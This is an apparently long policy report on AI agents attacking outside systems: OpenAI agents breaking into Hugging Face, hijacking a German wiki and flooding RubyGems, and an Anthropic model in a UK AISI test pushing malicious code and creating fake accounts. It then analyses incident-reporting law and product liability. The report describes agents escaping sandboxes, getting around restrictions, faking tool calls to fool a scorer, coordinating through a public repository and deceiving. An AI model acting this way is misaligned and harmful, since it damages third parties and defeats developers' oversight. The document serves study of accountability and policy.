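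TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* credits outside researchers, rather than OpenAI, with the discovery. The researchers were the first to tell the public, but two people familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept quiet while they dealt with Hugging Face. Four people also described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged a wider investigation, and says the wiki did not belong in a report on Hugging Face because the two incidents were unrelated.

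In the Hugging Face case in July, the people in charge were not informed. If the sources are right, at least some officials did know about the wiki case, but the public learned of it only after someone else found out.

### RubyGems

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 11 and 12 May, automated accounts flooded it with more than 2,000 packages. RubyGems closed new sign-ups on 12 May, removed over 500 malicious packages and reopened sign-ups four days later. Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* described code aimed at the library's own developers. Security companies were puzzled that many of the packages used elaborate methods to collect public information from British local government websites.

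Four months later, on 11 September, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, attributed the flood to internal OpenAI agents. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, but this is weak evidence because anyone can put those letters in a name. Willison (2026), in a blog post about the findings with the same title, is more persuaded by the agents' resemblance to the wiki agents, which OpenAI had confirmed as its own and which fetched similar files by similar tricks. The attribution is probably correct, but it is based on the packages and not on any record from inside OpenAI. The agents also tried to steal users' access keys, and Kitts and colleagues do not know whether the agents succeeded.

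They report that OpenAI had not told RubyGems it was responsible for the attack. Willison sees two possible explanations, both bad. Either OpenAI still could not find the attack in its own logs after two similar incidents, or it had found it and decided not to tell RubyGems.

### Who noticed, and who found the source

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built, ran and used the model | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, according to Kitts and colleagues |
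| Who was harmed | Hugging Face and some of its users | The wiki and its moderator; no theft or measurable damage known | RubyGems and people who wanted to open accounts |
| Who detected the activity on the victim's system | Hugging Face | The moderator | RubyGems |
| How long that took | At most 5 days | Less than 4 weeks | About a day |
| Who traced it to OpenAI | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | OpenAI officials, according to Reuters' sources, and outside researchers | Outside researchers |
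| How long that took | 9 days | Up to about 3 months | 4 months |
| Who made it public | Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI its own role | The researchers and Reuters | RubyGems announced the attack, the researchers its source |

In all three cases the victim noticed fairly quickly that something was wrong, but tracing the activity to OpenAI took much longer. A customer whose software goes wrong knows which company to call, but these victims had never bought anything from OpenAI that could explain what they were seeing. The main problem when there is no customer is therefore connecting the damage to the company that can stop it.

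Because of the delay, RubyGems could not ask OpenAI to stop the agents. It could delete packages and close for four days, but the agents published five more packages in late May and 83 more on 18 June. The wiki's moderator could not ask OpenAI either, and deleted pages one by one while the agents wrote new ones.

Hugging Face found out who was responsible soonest, partly through luck. It had detailed logs and the staff to study them. More importantly, the agents set off an alarm by attacking OpenAI's infrastructure that weekend, soon after Hugging Face's announcement. Without that attack, OpenAI might have gone on thinking of itself as a worried customer. In the other two cases, the researchers relied heavily on the agents' habit of naming themselves after their maker, which is not a reliable clue for future cases.

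### When someone else runs the model

Anthropic's models have also entered the systems of three outside organisations, and one model has filed visa forms on a live government site. A victim could find a case like the visa forms harder to spot than a break-in, because a form filled in by a model may look much like any other.

The most useful comparison with OpenAI's cases is a July 2026 test in which Anthropic supplied the model and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran it. The Institute was testing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, published in October, the Institute reported that the model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute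 found no resulting harm. The law firm Steptoe notes that agents in the Institute's tests, most of them running on Mythos 5, also used a public code repository as a shared message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done.

Anthropic published its own assessment, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, in the same month and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The Institute also replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, which did not lower the rate of attacks. Readers therefore have accounts of this incident from both the organisation that ran the model and the one that built it, and each had reason to stop the other from shifting the blame. For the Hugging Face incident, everything the public knows about events inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI, its staff talking to reporters, or investigators working on its terms.

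Separating the roles did not protect the software project, whose maintainer had not agreed to anything. The two detailed accounts also took about three months to appear, far longer than OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face. The Institute exists to study dangerous behaviour in AI models, so it was better placed than an ordinary business customer to recognise and explain what had happened.

### The cases nobody has found

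Known incidents are a poor guide to the total number. Within days of the report on the German wiki, Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Neither figure comes with the number of agents the companies ran, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

The incidents also don't show that OpenAI's agents behave worse than those of its competitors. Researchers could recognise OpenAI's agents partly because so many used the company's name, and a rival's agents might have edited the same kinds of websites without naming their developer. A company that publishes a 38-page report on its own failure will also look worse than one that publishes nothing.

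The times in the table have a similar bias because they cover only incidents that someone eventually traced to a developer. An attack from last spring that no one has traced would lengthen the average, but it can't be included yet.

The three cases in the table came to light mainly because they left traces on other people's computers. Agents had taken control of an OpenAI service by late June, and the public would probably never have heard of it if the agents had stopped there. Whether the law would have required OpenAI to tell anyone is a separate question. An agent that secretly weakened its successor's safety training would leave nothing on a public website for volunteers to find.

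## Whether the law required anyone to report the incidents

OpenAI told European regulators about the Hugging Face break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. California officials decided that their state's law did not require a report. Under both European and Californian law, the developer is the first to decide whether an incident must be reported, because at that stage it is often the only organisation that could know whose model was involved.

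Compulsory reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. By July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted it, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed that September.

### Reporting with two organisations and with one

Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets out how incidents involving high-risk systems are normally reported, and for hiring tools it takes effect on 2 December 2027. Suppose the logistics company's recruiters notice that the tool it bought ranks women below equally qualified men. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) includes discriminatory recruitment software among its reportable examples. The company must inform the vendor immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours (Taylor Wessing, 2025), and then the market surveillance authority.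 The vendor must report to the authority, normally within 15 days, though its first report may be incomplete. It must also investigate and correct the fault, but it may not change the tool in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authority.

Each organisation can reveal that the other failed to report an incident. A vendor that ignored the complaint would have to assume that the authority already had a copy. A company that kept quiet might find that another customer had reported the same fault.

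A company that built the tool itself has no vendor to send the 24-hour message to. It has to notice the failure, decide whether it is serious, and report itself. The deadline that would have applied to the vendor now applies to the company, and it starts once the company has established a link between the tool and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. An employer that never compares how its tool ranks men and women will not establish that link, so its deadline may never start.

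The decision about seriousness leaves plenty of room for argument. The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to any of these results:

- a person's death or serious harm to health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

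DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. If a vendor and a customer interpret "serious" differently, the more cautious one can write to the authority. When one company fills both roles, its lawyers settle on a single interpretation, and the authority may never learn that there was another.

### Deadlines for the most capable models

The relevant rule for a frontier developer's research agents is Article 55(1)(c). Under it, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. Deployers have no role in this procedure. Article 73 does not apply to these agents, because research is not a high-risk use.

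Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance does not cover Article 55(1)(c). The voluntary Code of Practice fills this gap by setting deadlines, which act legal lists in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The table compares these deadlines with those in Article 73.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
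| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The company's first report under the Code must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The company must also state what it has done and what it recommends the authorities do. It then sends an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses. According to act legal, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

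The Code's deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so its first report was due by 25 July. It seems to have told the Commission sooner, at least informally. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who said on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before their incidents became public. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so it would have told the Commission within about a day.

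The nine days between the start of the break-in and OpenAI's discovery do not count against this deadline. A developer that investigates slowly therefore gets more time to report, although Article 55 separately requires it to manage the risk.

The reporting forms are also designed for simpler accidents. Tech Policy Press criticises the draft guidance on Article 73 for focusing on single failures by single agents, with one cause for each incident. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and they shared what they learned. The Code at least requires the report to describe a chain of events, but it would be hard to identify the output that caused this incident.

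### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was reportable

Küsters gives the strictest reading of the Act in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the think tank cep, and argues that the break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally. Article 55(1)(c) applies to models that a provider has placed on the market. On this view, there is no clear channel for reporting such a case to the AI Office, and the problem will recur because companies run their most demanding capability tests before release.

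By contrast, in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

Considering the two models separately resolves much of this disagreement. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had to report serious incidents. Article 2(8) is little help to OpenAI because it covers only work done before a model reaches the market. OpenAI could hardly argue that the version it tested, with reduced safeguards, was a different model, because the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes as part of the same model's lifecycle.

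Küsters's argument is much stronger for the research model. OpenAI never intended to release the model and only a few of its staff worked with it, so even the broad reading of "putting into service" might not cover it.

A regulator could reply that Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and lawyers about how this limit applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems. The limit does not fit an escape very well, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data about a system, and nobody at OpenAI had planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers. A better reply is that breaking into another company is not "testing", even if it started as a test. That would remove the exemption, but the regulator would still have to show that OpenAI had placed the research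 model on the market.

OpenAI's duty to report therefore probably depended on its use of Sol, which ran roughly one agent in twenty. If OpenAI had used only the research model, the harm to Hugging Face might have been just as great, but it would have been far harder to show that anyone had to report it.

The break-in also had to be serious enough to report. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private repositories. The closest of the four harms in the Act's definition is serious harm to property, since none is a cyberattack as such. OpenAI would struggle to argue that copying code does not harm property because, as TNW notes, it signed the whole Code, which names cyberattacks and gives them their own reporting deadline. A company that had not signed the Code could make that argument.

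### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI did not treat its three incidents alike.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | RubyGems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's description | Security incident | Misalignment | Harmless tasks and retrieval of public information |
| Formal report to the AI Office | Yes | Accounts conflict | None by mid-September |
| Deadline under the Code | 5 days | None clearly applies | 5 days, if it was a serious cybersecurity breach |

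Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* is based on remarks by Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, on 7 September. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. Euractiv referred readers to its earlier article, whose headline used the same "tick-box" phrase that Reuters had quoted from Regnier, so the two outlets may have drawn opposite conclusions from one briefing. The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026) quotes Regnier as confirming receipt of "an incident report", which could conceivably have been the one about Hugging Face, but Reuters says explicitly that the report concerned the German site.

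Even if OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, it's unclear whether it was late. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face break-in with a conventional procedure for security incidents but treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company must report a serious security breach to the AI Office within five days, but The Next Web points out that no deadline in the Code obviously applies when a model behaves in ways nobody intended and causes no measurable damage. The staff who classify an incident therefore influence how soon, and perhaps whether, the company has to report it.

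A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents used the software library, which supports the researchers' attribution. It maintains that the agents did harmless tasks and collected public information, and says it could not confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

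Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. Alternatively, OpenAI may have found no evidence of an attack in its own records and so thought it had nothing to report. An outsider can't tell which explanation is right without those records. RubyGems could have described the damage to a regulator in May, but it did not know whom to name.

On 16 September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and disclosed several more cases. The framework may well reveal more incidents, but OpenAI wrote it and can change it. Before the framework appeared, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, made a similar point to Fortune (2026) and argued for wider disclosure laws that would apply to every company.

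### The AI Office asks its own questions

A regulator that suspects a company of underreporting can ask it for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

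OpenAI and Anthropic have both received requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin (2026) summarises in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Both companies had first volunteered documents, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Euronews describes this as an investigation into how the companies' agents came to hack outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, did not name the companies, but said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

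Wilson Sonsini says the AI Office can follow up by requiring access to models for evaluation, ordering companies to reduce risks, and fining them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. TNW adds that the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

A request for information partly makes up for the lack of a second organisation, because the company has to answer even if it has decided that an incident was not serious. But officials have to know what to ask about. They could ask about Hugging Face, the wiki and RubyGems because Hugging Face, OpenAI or outside researchers had made these incidents public. Mätzler says the AI Office has also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. A victim can use the complaint tool only after working out that an AI model was involved, and preferably whose model it was.

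The dispute over testing could also limit these powers. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the Act. If they are right, OpenAI could answer questions about Sol but refuse those about the research model, which did most of the damage. Its voluntary disclosures so far suggest that it might answer anyway, and refusing would be awkward after its public calls for more openness. A less cooperative developer would have more reason to argue in court that the exemption applies.

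### What counts as a critical safety incident in the United States

The state laws have a similar reporting duty with a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a *critical safety incident* identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, or changes or steals them, without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury
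- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk

In California the developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's ordinary deadline will be 72 hours. FoxxeLabs' *New York's AI Safety Reporting Law Sets Benchmark* presents New York's rule as more demanding than Europe's. New York's deadline is shorter than the five days the EU's Code allows for a cyberattack, but longer than the Code's deadline for a disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's rule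 also requires a company to report much less, since most cyberattacks injure nobody.

California's law was the only one of the three in force in July 2026. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury in the Hugging Face break-in, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena examined the elements of that clause the same month, before OpenAI and the outside investigators had published their detailed findings.

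The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. Arnold and Llerena thought this might count as deception against the developer, but that one could also describe the agents as using every available means to solve the task. Public reports did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

The later evidence is mixed. The outside investigators found that some agents had faked tool calls. These were aimed at the automatic scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring". Küsters, drawing on a presentation by OpenAI staff in August, argues that concealment was not the main problem. The agents' reasoning was often readable, but OpenAI had no reliable way to find the important passages among millions of records.

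**Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure how well the agents could exploit software in a closed environment, not to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met, and nothing published since weakens that view.

Arnold and Llerena find that a materially greater catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses in the statute. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, so greater ability alone cannot be enough.

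A reasonable counterargument is that the clause concerns the risk an incident demonstrates, and the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both. But evidence about scale is missing, since breaking into one technology company does not show that the same agents could have disabled a power grid or a hospital network.

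California's officials have said the incident did not meet the mandatory threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. That is a defensible reading of the third element, but it means a company must judge how much an incident changes the risk of a catastrophe before it knows whether it has to report. Arnold and Llerena object that governments need reports to make that judgement. A developer that is also the deployer and user has nobody outside the organisation to challenge its judgement.

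SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, and the reporting mechanism has to record whether the incident involved internal use. Hugging Face could have reported the break-in this way, but it would have had to explain, without access to the agents' reasoning, why the break-in qualified as a critical safety incident.

A report that complied with the law would not have told California much either. It had to include the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short, plain description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still want to know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, how long OpenAI took to regain control, and when it planned to restart the tests. OpenAI's August report and the outside investigation, neither of which California's law had required, answered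 several of these questions.

### Federal pressure without a statute

No federal law required OpenAI to disclose these incidents. In October 2026, without new legislation, the Super Intelligence Force, a federal AI task force that President Trump had just announced, demanded immediate disclosure from AI companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also issued voluntary practices.

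A company that wants good relations with Washington has reasons to comply with such a demand. But a demand is not a statutory duty that defines what counts as an incident, and companies may ignore voluntary practices. The developer still decides what to disclose, though it now faces more political risk if it stays silent and someone finds out.

### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations in September 2026. Two would widen the duty to report, one by covering near misses and the other by expressly including incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

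The Hugging Face case supports reporting near misses. On 5 July, responders at OpenAI found that something had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. No outsider had suffered harm, so OpenAI could reasonably treat this as an internal problem. If the takeover had counted as a reportable near miss with a five-day deadline, the report would have been due on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. Someone at OpenAI would have had to describe the chain of events, and might have told the leaders who didn't yet know about the agents' message board, although the AI Office could hardly have read the report and intervened overnight.

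Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify the rules on internal use through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a dedicated mechanism. For future incidents, this would resolve the dispute between Küsters and the lawyers who consider the incident reportable. But if Küsters is right about Article 2(8), the exemption is in the Act itself and guidance cannot remove it. Companies could voluntarily accept a wider duty by signing a revised Code, but binding those that do not sign would require amending the Act.

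A wide duty could also produce far too many reports. The outside investigators found faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7 percent, and most were trivial. If every one counted as a near miss, a week of testing could generate dozens of reports, and officials might overlook the takeover of an internal service among them. A sensible definition would focus on containment failures, such as agents reaching the internet without permission. Arnold and Llerena suggest a broader test, based on whether information is likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. They would let companies combine less urgent matters in periodic reports.

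The more serious objection is that broad reporting duties put the companies that monitor most closely at a disadvantage. Suppose two developers each have ten near misses in a year. One reads its agents' records carefully, finds eight and reports them all. The other barely monitors, finds one and reports it. Both have complied with the law, but the first looks eight times as dangerous, and its managers may wonder why they pay for so much monitoring. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information already attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones.

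A customer would weaken this incentive, because it might notice some of the failures that the developer missed. Without a customer, the rules have to give the developer a reason to look for failures. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could submit anonymous, aggregated reports, and want minimum requirements wherever a duty to report depends on what a company finds. For incidents, this would mean a minimum standard of monitoring, so that a developer could not avoid reporting by not reading its agents' records.

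GovAI recommends trial safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection when they report early and candidly. This would help the careful developer in the example with regulators, though not with newspapers. A badly designed safe harbour could also protect a company that reported only because it was about to be caught. The rules could prevent this by covering only incidents that the company reports before outsiders trace them to it and soon after its own staff do. OpenAI could then have qualified for protection over the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging Face had detected the attack but did not yet know whose agents were behind it. It could not have qualified over RubyGems, because researchers traced that attack to OpenAI before the company had reported anything.

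GovAI also wants more reliable ways to trace agents to the companies that run them, which would bring a second organisation back into the process. If RubyGems had been able to identify OpenAI's agents in May, it could have complained to OpenAI and to a regulator within days, much as a deployer would. It would then have mattered less whether OpenAI had noticed the attack or considered it serious. The identification would have to be somewhere the agents couldn't change it, for example in the network connections that the developer controls, since agents that get around other restrictions might also remove a label.

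## Who pays when a system was never sold

A report to a regulator doesn't compensate victims, who usually have to sue to recover their losses. Their chances depend on the kind of claim the law allows. Product liability is normally the easiest claim for someone hurt by a faulty product, but courts and legislators designed it for products that companies supply to others.

### Why product liability depends on supply

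Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant was careless. Strict product liability removes that step, so a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a home power tool had thrown a piece of wood at its user's head. The California Supreme Court established that a manufacturer is strictly liable for an article "he places on the market" knowing that people will use it without checking it for defects. The European Economic Community adopted its own version of the rule in 1985.

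The link to supply makes sense for ordinary goods. A buyer can't take a product apart to look for faults, whereas the manufacturer can test it, insure against claims and add the cost to the price. The manufacturer also normally loses control of the product at supply, which makes supply a convenient cut-off for defects that arise later.

These reasons apply unevenly to an AI agent that its developer uses only in-house. The company has no sales of the agent over which to spread the cost of claims. But a stranger whose files the agent deletes had even less chance than a buyer to inspect it. The company could also have changed or stopped the agent at any time.

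The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish county had made a fluid for flushing donor kidneys at one of its hospitals and used it at another. The fluid was defective and ruined a kidney meant for a transplant. Producers have a defence if they did not put a product into circulation, and the county relied on it because the fluid had never left its hospitals. The court rejected the defence because the county had used the fluid in treating a patient. However, it accepted that the defence can protect a producer when someone uses a product against the producer's wishes, for example before its manufacture is complete. A developer could cite that passage if its unfinished model escaped from a test.

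### What the new directive does with products for own use

The EU has replaced the 1985 law with the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it does not cover the Hugging Face break-in.

Under the directive, software is a product however a company supplies or uses it, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Article 4(10)(c) defines "manufacturer" to include anyone who "develops, manufactures or produces a product for their own use", so a company can't avoid the directive merely by having no customers.

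A company that builds a system for its own use may still have a defence. Article 11(1)(a) exempts a manufacturer that proves it "did not place the product on the market or put it into service". The better reading is that the company has to prove it did neither. If proving either were enough, such a company would almost always escape liability, because it has usually placed nothing on the market, and there would have been little point in including it among manufacturers.

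Once its staff in the Union are working with an agent, a company will find it hard to prove that it never put the agent into service. The AI Act's definition of putting into service requires a supply, but the Product Liability Directive's requires only that a product not already on the market be used for the first time in the Union "in the course of a commercial activity". The directive's examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices. An AI company whose Paris engineers write training code with an unreleased agent is using it commercially in the Union. Anyone harmed as a result would not have to show that the AI Act covers the model inside the agent.

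If only staff in San Francisco use the agent, the company has a much better defence, even when the agent damages a computer in France. A victim could argue that the agent is being used in France because it runs commands on a computer there, but a court might well find that the company was using it in California.

Tests are also difficult to classify. The directive has no general exemption for research, but a company could reasonably argue that a sealed evaluation of an unfinished model is not yet a commercial use. The argument is weak for a training snapshot that engineers rely on every day.

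Retraining can bring an older agent under the new rules. The European Parliament and Council treat a substantially modified product as a new one, and a recital applies this to changes from an AI system's continuous learning. If the Paris engineers had started using an agent in November 2026, a major retraining the following spring could move it from the 1985 directive to the new one. The company also can't avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared after the first day of use if the defect comes from software within its control.

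### One agent and three victims

Suppose the company gives its Paris engineers a new agent in January 2027. In March the agent gets around its restrictions while looking for spare computing power. It wipes a family's home storage device in Lyon and breaks into the servers of a rival company in Toulouse. It also restarts a cooling pump in the developer's own Paris data centre, injuring a technician who is repairing it.

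The family has the clearest claim. The directive compensates natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies, for only three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for professional purposes

The company would owe the family the cost of recovering their photographs and documents. If the family could restore everything from a free backup, they would probably have no material loss to claim, and they could claim for distress only as far as French law allows. If one parent kept client invoices among the family files, the directive would not cover those invoices, because it excludes data used even partly for professional purposes. If the agent had copied the files without damaging them, the family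 would have to rely on data protection law.

The rival company can't claim under the directive, even if the break-in cost it €2 million and the family lost €900. It has to use national liability law, which the directive leaves in place. The French Civil Code obliges anyone whose fault causes damage to repair it, so the rival would try to prove the developer's fault, perhaps by showing that it ignored a warning. The rival's insurer would face the same limits, because an insurer that pays a victim takes over only the victim's rights.

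The technician is a natural person with a physical injury, and the directive does not exclude employees. But French social security compensates employees for accidents at work without proof of fault, and in return they generally cannot bring an ordinary liability claim against their employer. The directive forbids national law from limiting a manufacturer's liability towards an injured person, but it does not affect social security schemes. It does not address cases where the employer is also the manufacturer, so a court would have to decide which rule prevails.

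The comparison with an agent bought from a separate vendor shows what each victim gains or loses when the roles combine.

| Victim | The company built the agent | The company bought the agent from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Claim under the directive against the company | Claim under the directive against the vendor; fault-based claim against the company |
| Rival company | Fault-based claim against the company | Fault-based claims against either or both |
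| Technician | Social security benefits; claim under the directive uncertain | Social security benefits; claim under the directive against the vendor |

An injured technician loses the most when the employer made the system. If a separate vendor made it, the technician can collect workers' compensation and also sue the manufacturer. When the employer is the manufacturer, the technician may be unable to sue.

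The directive does not compensate job applicants for unfair treatment by a hiring tool, whoever built the tool. Under one of its recitals, discrimination, invasion of privacy and purely financial loss do not by themselves trigger liability. A rejected applicant has to rely on equality law, under which the employer is already the obvious defendant.

### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have helped the rival company. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to connect the fault to the harm. If a claimant showed that a developer had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. Companies as well as individuals could have used this presumption.

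The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The proposal would have given claimants only limited help in cases involving in-house research agents, because its right to obtain evidence covered only high-risk systems, and AI research is not a high-risk use. For other systems, a court could have presumed the link only if it found the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove. The rival could probably have met that condition, since it can't see the agent's reasoning, but it would still have had to prove fault without the right to obtain evidence.

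### American claims that do not need a sale

American courts generally limit strict product liability to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. American law has no general equivalent of the European clause on own use, so someone hurt by an agent that its developer used only in-house would probably lose a product liability claim.

Lawsuits over ChatGPT show that releasing a system to the public can expose its developer to product liability claims. Florida sued OpenAI over its public chatbot in June 2026, alleging violations of product liability law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists further lawsuits from Los Angeles and San Francisco that the courts are handling together.

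People harmed by an unreleased agent must rely mainly on negligence claims. They have to show that the company owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their loss. Early warnings, such as the June alert after which OpenAI let its evaluation continue, are valuable evidence. But California courts usually reject negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a company in the rival's position would need to show damage to its property or use a more specific law, such as the state's computer crime statute.

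An employer is also liable for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work. This rule does not cover the agent's own actions, since the agent is neither an employee nor a legal person. But if an engineer carelessly gave the agent an administrator's password, the company would be liable for that mistake, and the victim would not have to prove that any executive knew about it.

The company's own employees face the same difficulty as in France. Workers' compensation pays for injuries without proof of fault but normally bars a lawsuit against the employer. California makes an exception for defective products that the employer made, but only if the employer sold or otherwise transferred the product for value to an independent third party, which then provided it for the employee's use. A technician hurt by an AI agent that the company never sold or transferred can't sue under this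 exception.

### Whether running an agent is abnormally dangerous

American law imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities even when nothing was sold. The standard example is blasting with explosives. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, the activity must be uncommon and must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

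Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should apply strict liability to training and deploying advanced AI. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the company left out a precaution it should have taken, and seldom asks whether it should have run the system at all. If nobody knows how to make a system reliably safe, a company could take all the recognised precautions and still expose strangers to a serious risk. Strict liability would make the company pay for the harm even then, which would give it a reason to run fewer dangerous systems, or none.

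This argument fits internal use well because the victims are third parties, who cannot negotiate protection in a contract or stop buying a product.

Weil also proposes a remedy for harm too large for any company to pay for. Suppose an internal project has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and the company could pay at most $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can expect to pay only $100 million of it. Weil would add the missing $900 million, as punitive damages, to the awards in smaller cases that arise from the same danger. If the company could expect ten such cases, it would pay an extra $90 million in each. Courts mostly reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so they or the legislature would have to change that rule.

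The best reply to the argument for strict liability comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a case about a leaking railway tank car. A federal appeals court refused to treat shipping a toxic chemical through the Chicago area as abnormally dangerous. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that careful handling could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

The Hugging Face incident is mixed evidence on whether better precautions would have worked. OpenAI believes its present monitoring would have raised the alarm in time, but the tighter restrictions it imposed shortly before the break-in had failed almost at once.

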